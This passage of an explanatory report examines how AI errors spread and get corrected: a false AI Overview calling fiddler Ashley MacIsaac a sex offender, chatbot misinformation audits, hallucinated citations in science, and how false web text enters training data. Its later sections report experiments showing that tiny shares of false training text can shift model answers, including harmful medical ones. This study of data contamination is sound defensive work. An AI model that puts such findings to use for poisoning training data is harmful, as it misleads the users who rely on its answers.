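The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned of Google's error from people who had already acted on it. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reports that in December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, confronted him with an AI Overview that falsely called him a sex offender. The First Nation cancelled his concert, which Particle.news' *Ashley MacIsaac Sues Google Over AI Summary* dates to December 19, and later apologised publicly.

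MacIsaac sued in the Ontario Superior Court in February 2026, asking for C$1.5 million. According to his claim, the summary said he had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child online and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. Particle.news reports that he also accused Google in the claim of not admitting responsibility or apologising. On July 29 he filed a notice ending the lawsuit, the Ontario radio station 105.9 The Region (2026) reported on August 19. The case ended without a judgment, so the court never decided whether Google was liable.

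MacIsaac filed the claim about two months after the cancellation and ended it more than five months later, which shows that a court is a slow route to a correction. Google can replace a summary at any point in such a period, so these dates, like those in the bakery case, do not show how long a correction took.

The First Nation's apology and the news coverage corrected the falsehood for the public. Both could reach people who had seen or heard of the summary and would never have searched for MacIsaac's name again. He is an award-winning musician, and a lesser-known person with the same problem could not expect national newspapers and broadcasters to clear their name.

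### New falsehoods still get through

NewsGuard regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims circulating at the time. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots did so in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise to companies making chatbots answer questions they would once have declined and giving them access to the web, including pages with false information.

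NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of a little over 28% in January 2026. The apparent improvement may not be real, since this audit covered eleven chatbots instead of ten and used different claims. NewsGuard tested the same eleven again in May but did not announce an overall rate. In NPR's July results, the six chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. That looks similar to the January figure, although NPR also counted muddled answers as failures.

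Each audit uses new claims, so the audits can't show how long an error lasts. A chatbot could correct every falsehood within a week and still do badly in every audit. The audits do show that the products remain vulnerable in the first days, before many good sources exist. Morgan Wack, who led the study of midterm fact-checks and has also audited chatbots, told NPR that chatbots give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

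In an audit published on September 25, 2026, NewsGuard also examined the pages chatbots cite. Seven chatbots gave 168 answers about elections, and 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site designed to look like a local newspaper. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that only one answer told the user this. The 48.2% isn't an error rate, because a partisan page can be accurate. But readers who don't know who is behind a page have less reason to look for a correction. NewsGuard has a commercial interest here because it sells ratings of news sites.

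Some errors persist even though the right answer is easy to find. A study for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products with practical questions about voting before the 2026 US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), summarising NPR's report of the study, gives error rates of one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

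In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on that answer would need the correction before the real deadline.

Models check claims much more accurately when they are given the right evidence directly. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and October 2024. Web search and extra reasoning did not make the models reliable, even though PolitiFact had already published its verdicts. When the researchers gave the models summaries of the relevant fact-checks, accuracy more than tripled on average, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Newer products may search better than those models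 did, but the result suggests that much of the delay comes from finding the correction, and less from models failing to use what they find.

### Retracted papers can look valid for years

Retracted papers are a good test of whether chatbots are slow to take up corrections, because each has a dated, official correction. The University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors* describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT to judge the quality of 217 papers, 30 times each. Journals had retracted most of the papers, and the rest had raised other serious concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers got relatively high scores.

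The researchers deliberately didn't ask ChatGPT whether the papers were retracted. Lead author Mike Thelwall told The Scientist, for *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, that this was because an ordinary user wouldn't ask. The study therefore left open whether the model lacked the information or had it but didn't use it.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models directly whether 161 papers had been retracted. All the papers had received a great deal of attention online, and journals had retracted them before October 2023. Thelwall gave the models each paper's title and abstract but no web access, so their answers could come only from their weights and the text supplied. All three models had training cutoffs at least nine months after the last retraction.

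| Model | Retracted papers it identified | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 of 161 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 of 161 | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 | 88% |

Even the correct answers often came with invented reasons. Gemma 3 correctly identified a retracted paper on superconductivity but gave data fabrication as a reason, whereas the journal's notice describes problems with the materials, measurements and data processing. In a comparison set of still-valid papers, the models wrongly called a paper retracted in only about 0.1% of usable answers, so they weren't simply guessing. All three models identified the same 14 retracted papers, far more than expected by chance, which suggests that their weights contained some information about retractions.

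A model trained after a correction has appeared may therefore still not use it. These papers were also a favourable sample, since their retractions had probably received more coverage than most. A later section discusses how models learn from such text and why a correction may fail to take effect.

AI tools with web access can still rely on retracted papers. *MIT Technology Review* tested four AI research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers, and beSpacific, a blog for researchers, reproduced the results. Elicit used 5 of the retracted papers in its answers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Some of the companies have since tried to fix this, and one said its search engine had lacked good retraction data until recently.

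Checking each paper against a current list of retractions before using it is far easier than retraining a model. A tool that does this can flag a new retraction as soon as the list includes it. A model without such a list may miss a retraction that is several years old.

### A repaired answer does not reach earlier users

All these repairs change what later users read. In the replies that NPR and Full Fact published, Google described updated answers, the search engine DuckDuckGo described continuous fixes, and OpenAI called factual accuracy an important focus. None mentioned notifying people who had already received a false answer. OpenAI's procedure for removing false statements about a person, described in the first section, doesn't include this step either.

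If the company doesn't notify people who received a false answer, a correction can reach them through the product only if they ask again. Suppose 1,000 people received a false answer, 5% of them later ask the same question, and 80% of the new answers are right. Then 40 people, or 4%, see the correct answer. These figures are invented, but the share of people who see the correction can't exceed the share who ask again, however quickly the company acts.

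Even 4% may be too high. Like a newspaper's silent edit, the new answer normally doesn't mention the old one, so even a user who remembers the first answer has two conflicting versions and no explanation. Someone who saved the first chat can also reread the false version at any time.

AI companies could in principle notify people of corrections more reliably than newspapers, which often don't know who read an article. When a user is signed in and the product saves conversations, the company has a record of who received which answer. Finding every copy of a falsehood would still be difficult, because the model may have worded it differently each time. The company would also have to search private conversations. A widely repeated error about a medicine or a voting deadline might justify that intrusion, but if the error was about a bakery's closing date, it would probably be enough to notify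 everyone who had recently searched for the bakery.

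## How many AI-invented references enter the scientific record, and how many are removed?

A chatbot can take account of a retraction only if somebody has noticed a problem and a journal has then issued the retraction. Hallucinated citations are the best errors to use for measuring how often AI mistakes get into published work and how often anyone removes them, because a cited work either exists or does not, and large databases list most of the works that do. Checking most other claims requires finding and weighing evidence, and two careful people may disagree about the result.

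An invented reference can look convincing. Nature (2026) describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found one whose title resembled that of his 2021 preprint (a paper posted online before peer review). The reference named Nature as the journal, although Cabanac had never formally published the preprint, and its DOI (the permanent code that identifies a publication) did not lead to the preprint. Models often assemble such references from fragments of real ones. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, analyzes one that GPT-4.1 produced about a marketing method. Some of the author names, the start of the title and the journal came from different real works, and the model made up the rest.

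### How the largest audit works

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. These were arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (preprints in biology), SSRN (working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities) and PubMed Central (peer-reviewed biomedical articles). The researchers took a random tenth of the PubMed Central articles.

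They looked up the title of each reference in an index built from two scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and accepted close matches to allow for misspelt titles. This left 4.9% of references unmatched. A language model then filtered out those that were not academic works, leaving 2.33%. The software had misread some of the remaining titles, and extracting them again lowered the figure to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if the search returned a clear match or if several papers consistently cited a work with that title.

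The references that failed every step are not all inventions. Some are real works that the databases lack, and others have garbled titles. Papers contained such references long before ChatGPT, and the unmatched share stayed fairly steady until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat that earlier share as the method's ordinary error rate and count only the later excess as hallucinated:

hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

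Suppose that 1.0% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% have none now. Of 100,000 new references, 1,400 are unmatched and about 400 of those are hallucinated, though the method doesn't show which ones. The study uses a regression to estimate the excess for each month, but the principle is the same.

Audits that check references by hand show why the subtraction is necessary. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. The check was deliberately conservative, so a few of the other 434 may also be invented, but counting all 464 would have exaggerated the problem about fifteenfold. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five automatic checkers. The one that caught the most faulty references (32 of 33) also flagged 36 of 71 sound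 ones.

### About 147,000 invented references in 2025

The excess began in 2023 and grew fastest from the middle of 2024. The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data.

| Collection | Hallucinated share of references | Roughly one in | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 256 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 476 | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 52 | 767 |
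| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 370 | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations in the four collections for all of 2025. The figure is less exact than it looks, partly because the researchers assumed that the trends up to August continued until December. In addition, nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they read only a tenth of the papers and apparently scaled up the result.

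Most of these references are in papers that otherwise cite real works. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of PubMed Central papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. SSRN is a partial exception, with increases of 7.4 and 2.0 points. A reader who looks up five references in a typical affected paper will probably find all five, so the errors are hard to notice. Because they are spread so thinly, removing them would mean correcting many thousands of papers individually.

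Small teams and inexperienced authors produced more than their share of hallucinated citations. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained them had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than senior authors on comparable papers. They probably know the literature less well, so they are less likely to be suspicious of an unfamiliar title.

### What the estimate may wrongly include, and what it misses

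The subtraction assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed at their old level without language models. If authors had started citing more obscure sources after 2022, or if databases were slow to list the newest works, the excess would include real publications. But the same rise appears in four collections with different subjects and different software for extracting references, so a single technical fault is unlikely to explain it. On arXiv, fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also have more hallucinated citations (a correlation of 0.44), as do individual papers with more of these signs. AI is therefore the most likely main cause of the increase, though this evidence can't establish who or what invented any particular reference.

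People also invented or mangled references before chatbots. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* traces one nonexistent work to papers dated 2019 and 2021. The baseline accounts for such cases as long as they stay about as common as before. If paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, produced more of them after 2022 without using AI, the method would wrongly count the extra ones as AI-generated.

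Other features of the audit make the estimate too low, which is why Zhao and colleagues call it a lower bound. The four collections cover only part of the scientific literature, and the audit works poorly in fields whose reference lists omit titles. The Google Scholar step may also treat an invented work as real if several papers have already cited it, a problem discussed in a later section.

The audit also counts only nonexistent titles, so it misses references that give a real title with false authors. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for 100 references without web search, 17 were entirely invented, 15 were correct and 68 had a real work's title but some wrong details. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example from a published paper, a reference with a real title and conference but no correct authors. Zhao and colleagues expect such cases to be few compared with the ones they count. Niimi's result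 makes this less certain, although many of the 68 had errors in details such as page numbers, which a careful author might fix without noticing anything odd.

The largest omission from these counts is real papers cited for claims they don't make. A database can confirm that a paper exists, but someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist at Northwestern University, considers inaccurate or biased AI citations of this kind a more important problem than fabricated references.

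### A stricter count finds far fewer

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in The Lancet of about 2.5 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. They confirmed 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of the papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice as many fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone.

Much of the gap probably arises because the teams could check different sets of references. Of 125.6 million references, Topaz's team verified only the 97.1 million with a DOI or a PubMed number. It then looked for references whose number led to a different work and whose title it could not find anywhere. An invented work often has no number to look up, so the excluded quarter may well contain most of the inventions. Practical Neurology notes that the validation estimated what share of flagged references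 really are fabricated (precision), but not what share of all fabricated references the audit caught (recall). The 4,046 are therefore a minimum, while the larger number is a statistical estimate that nobody can confirm reference by reference. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, also objected that the letter describes its AI-assisted screening in too little detail.

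Topaz's team found fabricated references in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found a similar rise at language technology conferences. In *HalluCitation Matters*, they report nearly 300 papers with hallucinated citations at three conference series in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting.

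Fewer invented references may be entering the record now. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations were fake, and found that recent models rarely invent citations, though some still do. However, they tested model output rather than published papers, and AI-invented references in papers from early 2026 came from models of 2025 or before. Better models also don't remove the fake references already in print.

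### What moderation and peer review let through

Moderators screen preprints before they appear on arXiv. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they were probably rejecting these manuscripts for other faults that tend to accompany invented references.

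Even so, an estimated 78.8% of all the hallucinated citations in submitted manuscripts got past arXiv's moderators. This figure counts citations, so it does not mean that arXiv accepted 78.8% of the papers containing them. The share is high because moderators, though good at choosing which manuscripts to reject, accept far more than they reject.

To test peer review, the researchers checked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references against the versions that journals later published. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the preprints' hallucinated citations. This figure covers only preprints that reached a journal in PubMed Central, so it measures how rarely reviewers, editors and authors remove a hallucinated citation from a paper they go on to publish. It does not count hallucinated citations that journals kept out by rejecting a paper.

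The true persistence of invented references could be somewhat lower than 85.3%, because some unmatched references are real works missing from the databases, and an editor has no reason to delete those. Multiplying the two percentages would not give a valid overall survival rate, because one describes arXiv and the other bioRxiv.

A journal's prestige offers limited protection against AI-invented references. In PubMed Central, the most influential tenth of journals had markedly lower rates and the least influential tenth had higher rates. Among the journals in between, rates varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

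### Publishers had acted on fewer than one paper in fifty

Topaz's team also checked what publishers had done about the 2,810 papers. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% remained uncorrected, so publishers had acted on about 45 by February 2026.

The 98.4% figure is weak evidence of how publishers respond once they know about an invented reference, because the audit did not appear until May and in most cases nobody may have told them. Many of the papers were also recent, some only weeks old, because fabricated references became more common throughout the period. A count of the same papers in 2027 would be a fairer test. But the figure does show how seldom anyone finds and fixes an invented reference without an outside audit.

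Among papers that journals retracted, the known lags range from about two to nine months. The Intellectual (2026), a Chinese science news outlet, gives the dates for three of the four cases below, and Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) covers the fourth.

| Paper | Published | Retracted | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of fertility in Hong Kong, *China Population and Development Studies* | About October 2025 | December 15, 2025 | About 2 months |
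| Editorial on academic freedom, *Journal of Further and Higher Education* | May 2026 | By November 19, 2026 | About 6 months |
| Article on biased medical algorithms, *Journal of Medical Ethics* | September 2025 | May 28, 2026 | About 8 months |
| Commentary on the ageing brain, *PNAS* | September 29, 2025 | July 6, 2026 | Just over 9 months |

In the fastest case, the corresponding author asked the journal for the retraction. The editorial took longer, although the journal's own editors wrote it. Retraction Watch reported that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references were nonexistent or had the wrong journal or authors. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, was already investigating by September 8. The decision therefore took up to ten more weeks. The editors could not explain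 how the references got into the editorial.

A research team writing for PNAS asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references, then submitted the result without checking it. Most of the dozen or so references did not exist. People who would never ask a chatbot to find literature may still use one for a clerical task like this, and may not think to check its output.

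All four lags are shorter than the one-year median for retracted ear, nose and throat papers. Invented references are easier to prove than faulty data, since an editor can search for a title in minutes. But the comparison makes the journals look faster than they are, because the slowest retractions haven't happened yet.

### Retract the paper or fix the reference?

Journals also disagree about what to do. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers and would check more carefully if they risked retraction. David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on how much the reference matters to the results. Topaz takes a similar view. In one paper in the audit, 18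 of the 30 references were apparently fabricated, but 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, and Topaz thinks a correction may be enough for those.

Correcting a paper that contains an invented reference is usually better than retracting it. Retracting every such paper would be simple and would probably deter carelessness, but it would also withdraw many sound results over a reference in the introduction. A correction needs to either replace the invented reference with a real source or remove the sentence that cited it, because deleting only the reference leaves the claim unsupported.

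Replacement references need checking too. Retraction Watch reports that a librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in an article on mental health after bowel surgery, published in a Springer Nature journal, did not exist. The author supplied a new list, which contained more nonexistent works, and then another with real ones.

Few corrections reach the researchers whose names appear on invented works, although they have an interest in knowing. Zhao and colleagues found that when these names belong to real people, those people tend to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications than researchers credited in comparable real references. In Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), Sarah S. Richardson recalls one exception, a March 31 email from the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* about a hallucinated citation to Richardson's work. Such a message can prevent confusion about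 authorship, but it doesn't reach the paper's readers.

### Retracted papers keep collecting citations

Retraction marks a paper as unreliable, but it doesn't stop other authors from citing it. *Continued use of retracted papers*, the biomedical analysis cited in the first section, examined 13,252 passages that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) mentioned the retraction. Citations of old retracted papers did eventually stop, but for years many authors kept citing them as if they were still valid. Some had probably finished writing before the notice appeared, and others may have used a saved copy.

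Nobody can yet say whether papers retracted for invented references will follow this pattern, because all four retractions in the table are less than a year old. A sound experiment that cites one nonexistent paper in passing poses little risk to later authors who rely on the experiment. Reviews are more worrying because their conclusions depend on the works they cite, and Topaz's team found a fabrication rate 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Tay points out that other authors can summarise and cite one unreliable paper until its claims look like a field's consensus.

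The legal database Westlaw warns readers faster than journals do. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, Westlaw adds a notice to court documents that discuss unverified, probably AI-generated citations, usually within a day or two of adding the document to its database. It keeps the false citations as part of the official record but doesn't link them. The comparison is a little unfair to journals, since a court has already exposed the false citations by the time Westlaw adds its notice, but it shows that a known error can be labelled within days rather than months.

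### Penalties have mostly targeted new papers

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Such evidence includes hallucinated references and chatbot remarks left in the text. Research Information reports that after the ban, arXiv will accept these authors' papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. CERN Courier (2026) calls the policy a "one-strike rule".

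The rule deters only authors who expect their references to be checked. Research integrity experts welcomed it but doubted arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The estimate that nearly four-fifths of hallucinated citations passed moderation supports their doubt, although it predates the ban.

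Conferences can check papers while authors are still seeking publication. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026, a large conference on language technology, examined the final versions of accepted papers and found citations of nonexistent works in more than 100. The organisers issued a statement on rejecting such papers outright. The citations had already passed peer review, but removing them before publication requires no retraction.

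Journals' responses vary more. Taylor & Francis returns a manuscript to its authors if it contains worrying references, and usually rejects it if they make up more than a small proportion of the total. PLOS was still exploring ways to screen references across all its journals in May, and it doesn't automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent. A spokesperson for the Science journals told the news site STAT that they already use automatic checks and had found no invented references in their published papers. Topaz's team also wants publishers to screen their back catalogues, the only one of these measures that would remove references already in print.

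### Ordinary web text is harder to check but easier to change

Zhao and colleagues argue that science is probably the field best equipped to catch invented references, because it has databases of published work, norms about citing sources, and several rounds of review. Most invented references still get through. The researchers expect similar errors to be more common, harder to detect and less often corrected in journalism, government reports and company documents.

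The argument is strong on detection. In June 2026, Techdirt published an article by Josh Richman about News-USA Today, a website that had quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, within two months. The foundation could be sure they were invented because it knows who works there, much as a reference can be checked against a database of papers. Most statements on the web can't be checked against a list like that, and most sites have no reviewer whose job is to consult one.

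The share of hallucinated references in PubMed Central, 0.27%, cannot be used to estimate the share of false sentences on websites, because the two measures have different units, authors and uses of AI. Corrections can also be faster outside science. The White House replaced its children's health report on the day journalists exposed the invented studies, while PNAS took nine months to retract a commentary. A website's owner can change a page at once, without an investigation or a notice. But usually nobody has both discovered the error in ordinary web text and persuaded the owner to act, and no audit has yet measured how often someone does.

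## What happens to an error and its correction when web text becomes training data?

Errors on the web, even corrected ones, can also enter the weights of future models, because the web is the largest source of their training text. The New York Times took 17 days to replace its invented "turncoats" quotation from Pierre Poilievre, and critics such as Cyca repeated the quotation in separate articles explaining that it was false. Few developers disclose their training text, so outsiders can't tell which of these pages, if any, a particular model was trained on. But the usual steps from web page to model are well known, and editing a page affects the result differently from publishing a separate rebuttal.

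### From web page to training text

First, a crawler has to download the page. The non-profit Common Crawl scans the public web and publishes each scan as an open archive, which many developers use. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counts 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026, or about one every 40 days. If the crawler visits a page once in each crawl, an error that stays up for 17 days has roughly a 40% chance of entering the archive, and one that stays up for much longer than 40 days is almost certain to enter it. Each crawl is a separate snapshot, so correcting the page later does not change the stored copy.

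The Times article is probably missing from this archive. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) reports that Common Crawl had stopped collecting the newspaper's articles because of copyright concerns. But the archive may contain other sites that copied the quotation, which the Times can't edit.

Software then extracts the main text of each page and discards menus and other clutter. It may also discard a correction notice that sits outside the main text. Losing the notice would do little harm if the page's owner has replaced the false words. But a retracted paper usually keeps its original text, so it looks valid without the notice.

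Next, developers remove duplicates, which could reduce many copies of a false sentence to one, but many copies get through. C4, a widely used dataset made from a 2019 crawl, was supposed to keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage. Cheng and colleagues found the same passage in two of its documents, with only the spacing changed. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained Wikipedia articles that other sites had copied. A stricter program may treat the false and corrected versions of an article as duplicates, because they differ by only a sentence, and keep one without checking which is true.

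Quality filters remove text that developers don't want a model to imitate. C4's filters, for example, discarded pages with obscene words or standard template text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) point out in *Layer of Truth* that such filters target spam and toxic language and are not designed to catch plausible statements that contradict established facts. An invented quotation in a well-written article would pass unless a filter removed it for some other reason, such as the whole site being on a blocklist.

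Developers then decide how much text to take from each source and may repeat sources they trust. The Pile, a public dataset from 2020, includes its copy of Wikipedia three times. Repeating a source multiplies the correction if the source has already made it, but otherwise multiplies the error.

During training, the model learns to predict the text in this mixture, and nothing marks a sentence as out of date. Developers later fine-tune the model on example conversations and ratings to make it a useful assistant. Fine-tuning can make the model more cautious, but it is unlikely to correct a particular quotation unless the examples include it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) cites earlier work in which some effects of false training text survived fine-tuning.

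### An edited page and a fact-check leave different text behind

Suppose ten websites repeat a false claim, each in its own words, and a first crawl captures all ten. Before the second crawl, either eight of the owners correct their pages, or all ten pages stay unchanged and three fact-checkers publish articles denying the claim. The table counts the resulting documents, assuming the second crawl also captures every page.

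| Training text | Pages stating the falsehood | Pages stating the truth instead | Fact-checks repeating the claim to deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crawl only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second crawl only, after eight edits | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Both crawls, after eight edits | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Second crawl only, after three fact-checks | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Both crawls, after three fact-checks | 20 | 0 | 3 |

Each edit replaces a false page with a true one in the second crawl. A fact-check only adds a page, and that page repeats the false claim. Edits lose much of their advantage if the developer uses both crawls, because the first still contains all ten false pages. Perfect duplicate removal would reduce both the 12 false pages and the 20 to 10, since it would count each unedited page once.

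Fact-checkers have a practical advantage because they don't need anyone's permission to publish. Getting eight website owners to edit their pages could take far longer than publishing three articles.

### Why old versions persist

A model's knowledge of a source can be years older than its stated training cutoff. To measure this, Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and calculated how well each model predicted them. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicted best.

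RedPajama, a set of open models, had an effective cutoff in mid-2019, even though its training text included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that text were versions from before 2023. Many came from recent crawls, because other sites keep old copies of Wikipedia articles online and crawlers collect them again. A crawl from 2023 can contain versions from as early as 2016.

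Models trained on the Pile were the exception, with an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the Pile includes three times. After the Pile's makers removed duplicates, including the extra Wikipedia copies, models trained on the result had an earlier effective cutoff. Removing duplicates can therefore weaken a correction if the duplicates were copies of the corrected version.

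These results are averages over thousands of articles, so they can't show whether a model learned a particular correction. They do suggest that old training text is more likely to contain whichever statement was online longest. If a Wikipedia article was wrong from 2016 until an editor fixed it in January 2023, most of the copies in RedPajama's training text would contain the error. An error that appeared in January 2023 and lasted a week would be missing from most copies, because they would be older. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and developers of newer models may select text by date more carefully.

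### How often must a model see a fact?

The more often a fact appears in training text, the more likely a model is to recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a strong, roughly linear relationship between frequency and recall, which emerged early in training. No fixed number of repetitions guarantees recall. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) explains that a model may answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly after processing more text, so the study measures accuracy as a function of how often a fact has appeared in training.

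*LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with about a billion parameters after every 20,000 training steps. The model kept learning some facts and forgetting others, and it learned the highest percentage of facts in the last 20,000 steps. A correction that appears late in training may therefore have some advantage over an error that appeared only early on.

Language models are better able to use a fact when their training text words it in varied ways. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught small models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When the training text only repeated the statement in two fixed formats, the models could often state the fact but not apply it. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher when a grader accepted a restatement of the fact than when the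 grader required an answer to the question. With 24 varied examples per fact, this gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. By the same logic, an error that many sites reword may do more harm than one they copy word for word, and AI makes rewording easy.

### How little false text is enough?

Churina and colleagues measured what happens when true and false statements conflict in training data. They continued training Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on texts about 52 well-known facts, written in the style of news, forums, encyclopedias and other sources. Some texts gave the right answer (the cheetah is the fastest animal), and the rest gave a plausible wrong one (the tiger).

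| Share of texts with the wrong answer | Share of responses giving the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

Even when half the texts were wrong, fewer than a third of the responses were wrong. One likely reason is that the models had already learned most of the right answers before the experiment. That would not help with a new falsehood about a village bakery, because a model would have learned little or nothing about the bakery beforehand.

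Tian and Rizoiu found a large effect with a much smaller share of false text. They used Facebook posts from January 2020 that claimed police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during bushfires in the Australian state of New South Wales. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained one group of models on the false posts, another on corrected versions of them and a third on neutral text. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text for the first two groups.

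The researchers then asked each group of models for 36 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts gave 15 answers claiming that police had arrested people for arson, compared with three from models trained on the corrected posts and one from those trained on the neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts didn't mention arson, so the models usually brought it up unprompted. The corrected posts, which resemble edited web pages, prevented most of the false answers. The experiment covered only one story and three training runs per group, and the models trained on the false posts gave between two and eight false answers out of 12, depending on the run.

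The 1.76% is consistent with the results of Churina and colleagues because the two shares have different denominators. The false posts were a small part of all the training text, but nothing else in the added text contradicted them. In the cheetah experiment, the 10% was a share of the text about the facts in question, and the other 90% gave the right answers. In a medical study by Alber and others, summarised in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the share was even smaller. Misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training data, yet harmful responses to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests did not change. The proportion of the whole web that is false is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a rare topic on which few pages give the right answer.

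A model may still learn a false story from text that corrects only part of it. Only seven of the 15 false answers about arson gave the number 183. In a further test, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on passages with the correct number, 24, but the false wording "arrests for arson". These models repeated the false story in 58.3% of responses. Models trained on passages with the wrong number but the correct legal wording never repeated it. A newspaper that corrected the number but left the word "arrests" would have fixed the less important error.

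*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether training favours the truth when true and false statements are equally common. The study trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main comparison gave it 59%. When all the errors for each type of problem came from one false rule, the figure was 48.8%, and slightly closer to 50% after allowing for the length of the solutions.

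The difference between varied and consistent errors may also apply to hallucinations, although maths problems and tiny models are very different from news stories and commercial chatbots. If a chatbot gives a different wrong birthday each time, as in the test by Kalai and colleagues, the errors have little in common for a later model to learn. But a model could learn a wrong birthday that many websites copy, because that error is as consistent as the truth.

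### Do models learn a claim from text that denies it?

A fact-check of the Poilievre quotation has to mention both Poilievre and the word "turncoats". Training on it could teach a model that the quotation is false, but it could also strengthen the association between the name and the word. Which effect is stronger matters to fact-checkers, but the experiments above don't settle it, because none of them trained a model mainly on denials and then tested whether it treated the denied claims as true.

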